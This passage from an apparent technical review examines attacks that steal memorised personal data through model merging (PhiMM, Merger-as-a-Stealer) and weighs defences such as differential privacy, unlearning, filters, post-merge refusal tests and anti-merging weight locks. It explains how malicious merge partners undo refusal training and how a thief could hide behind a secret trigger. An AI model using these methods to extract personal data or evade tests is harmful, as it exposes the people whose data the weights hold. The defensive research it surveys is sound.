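Defences against backdoors try to remove what the attacker added to the merge. Stolen personal data comes from the victim's own weights, so the victim can also act before the merge, by leaving less personal data in the model it hands over. Neither paper on data theft tested a defence. Guo and colleagues list the lack of a tested defence as a limitation of PhiMM and suggest finding and pruning the part of the weights that responds to phishing requests. In the closest test, on RogueMerge, pruning cut the extraction of hidden instructions by about half.

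Researchers have measured how differentially private training affects accuracy in merged models and how averaging affects memorisation. The arguments for most other measures are based on tests with single models or on how the two attacks work.

### Keeping personal data out of the weights

If a company replaces names, addresses and numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning, the model cannot memorise the originals, and neither attack can retrieve them. A chatbot that needs customers' addresses can get them from a database that checks who is asking. However, tools that search for personal details miss some, and the model can still memorise those. It can also memorise the rest of a letter, which may be enough for PhiMM's membership test to show that the letter was in the training data.

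Removing duplicates should help too, since Rashid and colleagues found that repetition had the largest effect on extraction. Email archives repeat details in replies, forwarded messages and signatures, so removing only exact copies would leave many repeated details in place. The victim's model in Merger-as-a-Stealer may have been trained on each address 80 times, and ordinary records without duplicates would probably have leaked much less.

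Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but it may only make the model less likely to output that data. In *The Janus Interface*, a little fine-tuning restored addresses that a model seemed to have forgotten. Merging, like fine-tuning, changes the weights after unlearning. Before handing over its model, a company can check for remaining data by writing the start of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. If an address the model was meant to forget appears, the weights still hold it, and an attack like Merger-as-a-Stealer could extract it.

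In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) locate the circuits (groups of connected components inside a model) that produce personal data and edit them directly. This reduced the recall of personal data by up to 65%, and to as little as 0.01% when combined with differential privacy. They also found that these circuits persist after other defences. Merging adds other contributors' changes to the edited weights, so a company would have to measure the leakage again afterwards.

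Such measurements can miss data if they use only one language. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) studies whether prompts in one language can extract details that a model learned in another. It warns that testing unlearning or differential privacy in a single language may substantially underestimate the exposure of personal data. The study did not cover government identifiers, financial data or health data.

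### What differential privacy guarantees after a merge

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. For any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, the probability that training on D produces a model in any given set is at most e^ε times the probability that training on D′ does, plus δ.

The guarantee survives a merge with a hostile model. Suppose the attacker built that model without the victim's data. Hold it fixed, along with the other models, the merging rule and the random choices the chatbot makes when it picks words. The victim's weights then determine the whole conversation, including the attacker's later questions, which depend on earlier answers. Let T be any set of conversations that the attacker would count as a success, and let S be the set of victim's models that lead to them. Then

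P(conversation in T, given D) = P(victim's model in S, given D)
≤ e^ε × P(victim's model in S, given D′) + δ
= e^ε × P(conversation in T, given D′) + δ

The random choices do not depend on the victim's records either, so averaging over them preserves the inequality. Under this post-processing property, nothing anyone does to a private model's weights can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. The guarantee still holds if someone merges in a phishing model, uses a larger coefficient, sends a million queries or asks a question in another language.

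A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. When δ = 0, whatever an attacker observes can multiply their odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, then at ε = 1 the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. If a person has five records, changing all of them takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, so the limit on the multiplier becomes e^(5ε). At ε = 1 that is about 148, which raises the maximum probability to 99.3%.

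| ε for one record | Highest probability of membership, one record | Highest probability of membership, five records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

The same factor limits extraction. Suppose a model trained without a person's record would output the random five-digit number in it once in 100,000 attempts. With the record in the training data, the rate is at most 0.003% at ε = 1 and 3% at ε = 8. If the number appears in ten training examples, as it may have in Merger-as-a-Stealer, the bound at ε = 1 rises to 22%. Differential privacy protects an email address much less if it can be inferred from the person's name, because a model can produce it without the record.

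These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve far less, as in the MERL test at ε = 10.

### When the guarantee fails

Personal data needs protection in every training stage that uses it, not only the first. In Merger-as-a-Stealer, the victim's refusal training included the real addresses as examples of bad answers. A company that trained privately on its records and then ran that refusal training without that protection would lose the privacy guarantee from the first stage.

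A differential privacy guarantee for one contributor's model doesn't cover what other contributors' models reveal about the same records. If PhiMM's auxiliary data came from a leak that included the victim's own records, the attacker's model could reveal them however carefully the victim had trained. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply the post-processing argument to merging, assuming that each record contributes to only one of the merged models. If three contributors instead each train at ε = 1 on the same person's record, the combined limit is ε = 3. Choosing the merging coefficients by testing on the private records would also weaken the guarantee, because it uses those records again.

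Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, consider an owner with several models trained on the same data with different levels of privacy protection. They prove that a merging rule that doesn't take into account how the models were trained cannot guarantee more privacy than the least protected model, unless it barely uses that model. Averaging a private fine-tune with an ordinary fine-tune of the same customer records therefore gives no general privacy guarantee.

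Liu and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records. A program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and that δ, so a company that wants to protect every individual needs a much smaller δ.

### What private training costs in accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained private models for eight image tasks using CLIP and eight text classification tasks using the language model RoBERTa-Large. At ε = 4, the separate models averaged 79.7% on the image tasks and 80.6 on the text tasks. Merging them with TIES reduced these averages to 57.5% and 74.3.

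The paper does not include merges of models trained without privacy, so it cannot show how much of the loss is due to privacy. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; a different group from PhiMM's inventors) allows a rough comparison because it used the same eight image tasks and the same size of CLIP model. Its separate models averaged 88.8% accuracy, and their merge by task arithmetic averaged 67.2%. The private models of Liu and colleagues averaged 79.7% before merging and 54.2% after. Privacy thus seems to have lowered accuracy by about 9 points before merging and 13 after, though the two groups trained their models differently.

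Liu and colleagues explain the extra loss by an approximation:

increase in loss from merging ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

The distance is how far the merge moves the weights from the separate model, and the curvature is how sharply the loss rises around that model. Private training increased both. DP-Merging searches for weights where the loss is flatter and penalizes moving away from the base model. The penalty uses only public weights, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The search uses the private data twice in each step, and the privacy calculation has to include both uses.

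| ε | Images, ordinary private training | Images, DP-Merging | Text, ordinary private training | Text, DP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 52.8% | 58.6% | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 57.5% | 62.1% | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 62.0% | 66.7% | 76.3 | 77.8 |

The text column averages accuracy with other scores on a scale of 0 to 100. DP-Merging helped most where the protection was strongest, but a merge at ε = 1 still performed clearly worse than one at ε = 8. All these models classify images or text, so we can infer little from the figures about how much performance a chatbot would lose. Liu and colleagues measured only task performance, not whether an attacker could extract data from the models.

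### Why averaging makes models forget, and why theft still works

Merging can itself reduce memorisation. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each. All three sets contained the same 1,000 articles, and the rest were different. They then averaged the models. Their measure of memorisation compares how well a model predicts a text with how well the original GPT-2 does. A value of 1 means no difference, and lower values mean more memorisation.

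| Model | Articles only A saw | Articles only B saw | Articles all three saw | Perplexity on new articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| Model A | 0.22 | 1.48 | 0.22 | 35.3 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The averaged model forgot much of what only one parent had memorised and kept what all three had memorised. Zaman and colleagues found in related experiments that shared knowledge tends to be stored in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones, so averaging dilutes the unshared knowledge. They suggest splitting a private dataset, training a model on each part and averaging the results, though this would protect only people whose details appear in a single part.

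The forgetting was also far from complete. The figures appear to be ratios of perplexities. If so, the averaged model would score about 1.3 on new articles (30.6 divided by 23.5), about twice its score of 0.66 on training articles. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities could use that gap in a membership test.

PhiMM's results fit this pattern. Merging with the phishing model weakened the older prefix attack, but the phishing request worked better because the attacker had trained the phishing model to answer it. In *Fuse to Forget*, no attacker contributed a model. The change was even larger in Merger-as-a-Stealer, because refusals had blocked access to almost everything the victim's model had memorized before the merge.

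The victim's weights also had a larger coefficient in the theft experiments. It was 0.5 in PhiMM and 0.8 in Merger-as-a-Stealer, compared with one third for each model when three are averaged. In the Enron test, PhiMM's two parent models were also trained on emails from the same company, so names and places in both halves would survive as shared knowledge.

Zaman and colleagues tested only weighted averages of small models. TIES, the merging method with which PhiMM worked best, may preserve more personal data. A company that relies on merging to dilute that data therefore needs to know which method the other side will use.

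### Merging only part of each model

In partial merging, each contributor divides its model into a shared part and a private part. The contributors merge only the shared parts, and each combines the result with its own private part. They never receive each other's private weights, so they cannot extract anything that only those weights contain.

Whether keeping some layers private protects personal data depends on where the model stores that data. *The Janus Interface* reports that GPT-2's earlier layers still held much of what the model had learned about email addresses, so a contributor who kept only the last layer private might share the addresses anyway.

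*An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests a different danger, that an attacker could build a copy of the private part that works as well as the original. Its eight scenarios vary how much the attacker already knows of the training data, the weights and the model's structure. Knowing even a small fraction of any of these was enough to recover a significant portion of the private model's performance. Withholding weights is therefore weak protection for the skills in them. The result does not show that partial merging leaks personal data, because an attacker can copy a model's abilities without reading its training records.

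### Filters, query limits and tests after the merge

An operator can scan the chatbot's answers and block anything that looks like personal data. This should work fairly well against Merger-as-a-Stealer, because email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers have recognisable formats. Against PhiMM, it would catch these kinds of detail but miss many others. Places were the easiest details to extract from Enron and the court judgments, but a chatbot that could not mention places would be of little use. Filtering does not stop PhiMM's membership test, because the answers contain no new personal data.

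The operator could instead block answers that contain exact details from its own customer records. But an attacker could ask the chatbot to repeat an address and learn from a blocked answer that the address is in the records. Attackers can also ask for an answer with spaces between the letters or in another alphabet, so the filter has to recognise disguised versions of the details.

Query limits slow bulk theft. They would hinder the older attacks that Nakka and colleagues tested, which used up to 440 queries per person, but Merger-as-a-Stealer can obtain an address with one direct question. An attacker limited to 100 questions a day could ask about 200 people in two days. PhiMM also needs only one request for each text, although a limit would slow a search of many websites for the merged model.

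Repeating the refusal tests after the merge is the most direct check for Merger-as-a-Stealer. In the main experiments, the merged models leaked at least one address in eight, so even a short test would expose the change. If 300 varied questions reveal no real details, the true leak rate for questions like those is probably below 1%. The organisation that runs the merge does not have the victim's records, so the victim should run this test before the other contributors get access to the merged model.

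The questions need to differ from those in the refusal training. Lu and colleagues used only direct questions, but they note that a stronger attacker could have another language model write better ones. A tester can do the same and can also ask questions in other languages. To detect PhiMM, the test must also include passages with blanks to fill in and questions about whether a text was in the training data. A thief could still evade all these tests by making the malicious model respond only to a secret trigger, as Zhang and colleagues did for other attacks.

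If the merged model fails the test, the organisation can reject it or retrain it to refuse. The attacker can't change the weights after this retraining, so it removes the opportunity that Merger-as-a-Stealer exploits. But the addresses would probably remain in the weights, so another merge could expose them again.

### Changing a model so that nobody can merge it

Some developers publish a model but do not want others to merge it into products without permission. Several methods alter the model's weights so that it works normally alone but performs poorly when merged with other models. *Model Unmerging* (2025) introduces one such method, MergeLock, and tests it mainly on CLIP image classifiers but also on the text generator Flan-T5.

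This protection works because different weights can compute the same thing. In a model's attention part, two sets of weights act only through their product. Suppose they are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. The owner multiplies the first by a secret factor of 10 and divides the second by 10, giving 20 and 0.3, whose product is still 6. Averaging this model with an ordinary one that has 2 and 3 gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is 18.15 instead of 6. Real methods use secret matrices instead of a single factor. One such method, PaRaMS, also reorders the units in the feed-forward part.

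Guo, Zheng and colleagues undid these changes in June 2026. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the base model's weights are typically 100 to 1,000 times as large as the task vector. A protected model is therefore almost entirely a disguised copy of the public base model. The attacker calculates the matrix that would bring each protected attention matrix closest to its public counterpart. For the feed-forward part, the attacker matches each unit to the most similar unit in the base model and restores the order. The attacker does not need to know whether or how the owner protected the model.

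The table shows the merged model's accuracy on the protected model's task, averaged over the eight image tasks.

| Protection | Merged as published | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | 4.6% | 27.4% |

On Qwen2-7B, a text generator, MergeLock lowered the average score from 49.1% to 2.3%, and the attack restored it to 49.0%. These experiments are stronger evidence than the paper's theorem about attention weights, because the theorem only limits the recovery error to the length of the task vector. An attacker who recovered just the base model, without the new skill, would also meet that limit.

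MergeGuard works during fine-tuning by spreading the changes over more weights. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reports a negligible loss of accuracy when the model works alone, but Guo, Zheng and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.5 points, and almost 11 on one task. Their own defence, ARF, moves the attention weights further from the base model during fine-tuning and then disguises them with a secret matrix. ARF reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points and resisted their attack best, but they designed both the attack and the defence.

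None of these methods would stop PhiMM or Merger-as-a-Stealer. They protect an owner against unauthorised reuse, but the victim of data theft wants the merge to work, and locking its own model would spoil the merged one. They also don't hide personal data in a published model. Disguising a model without changing its answers doesn't remove what it has memorised, and anyone who downloads the model can query it directly.
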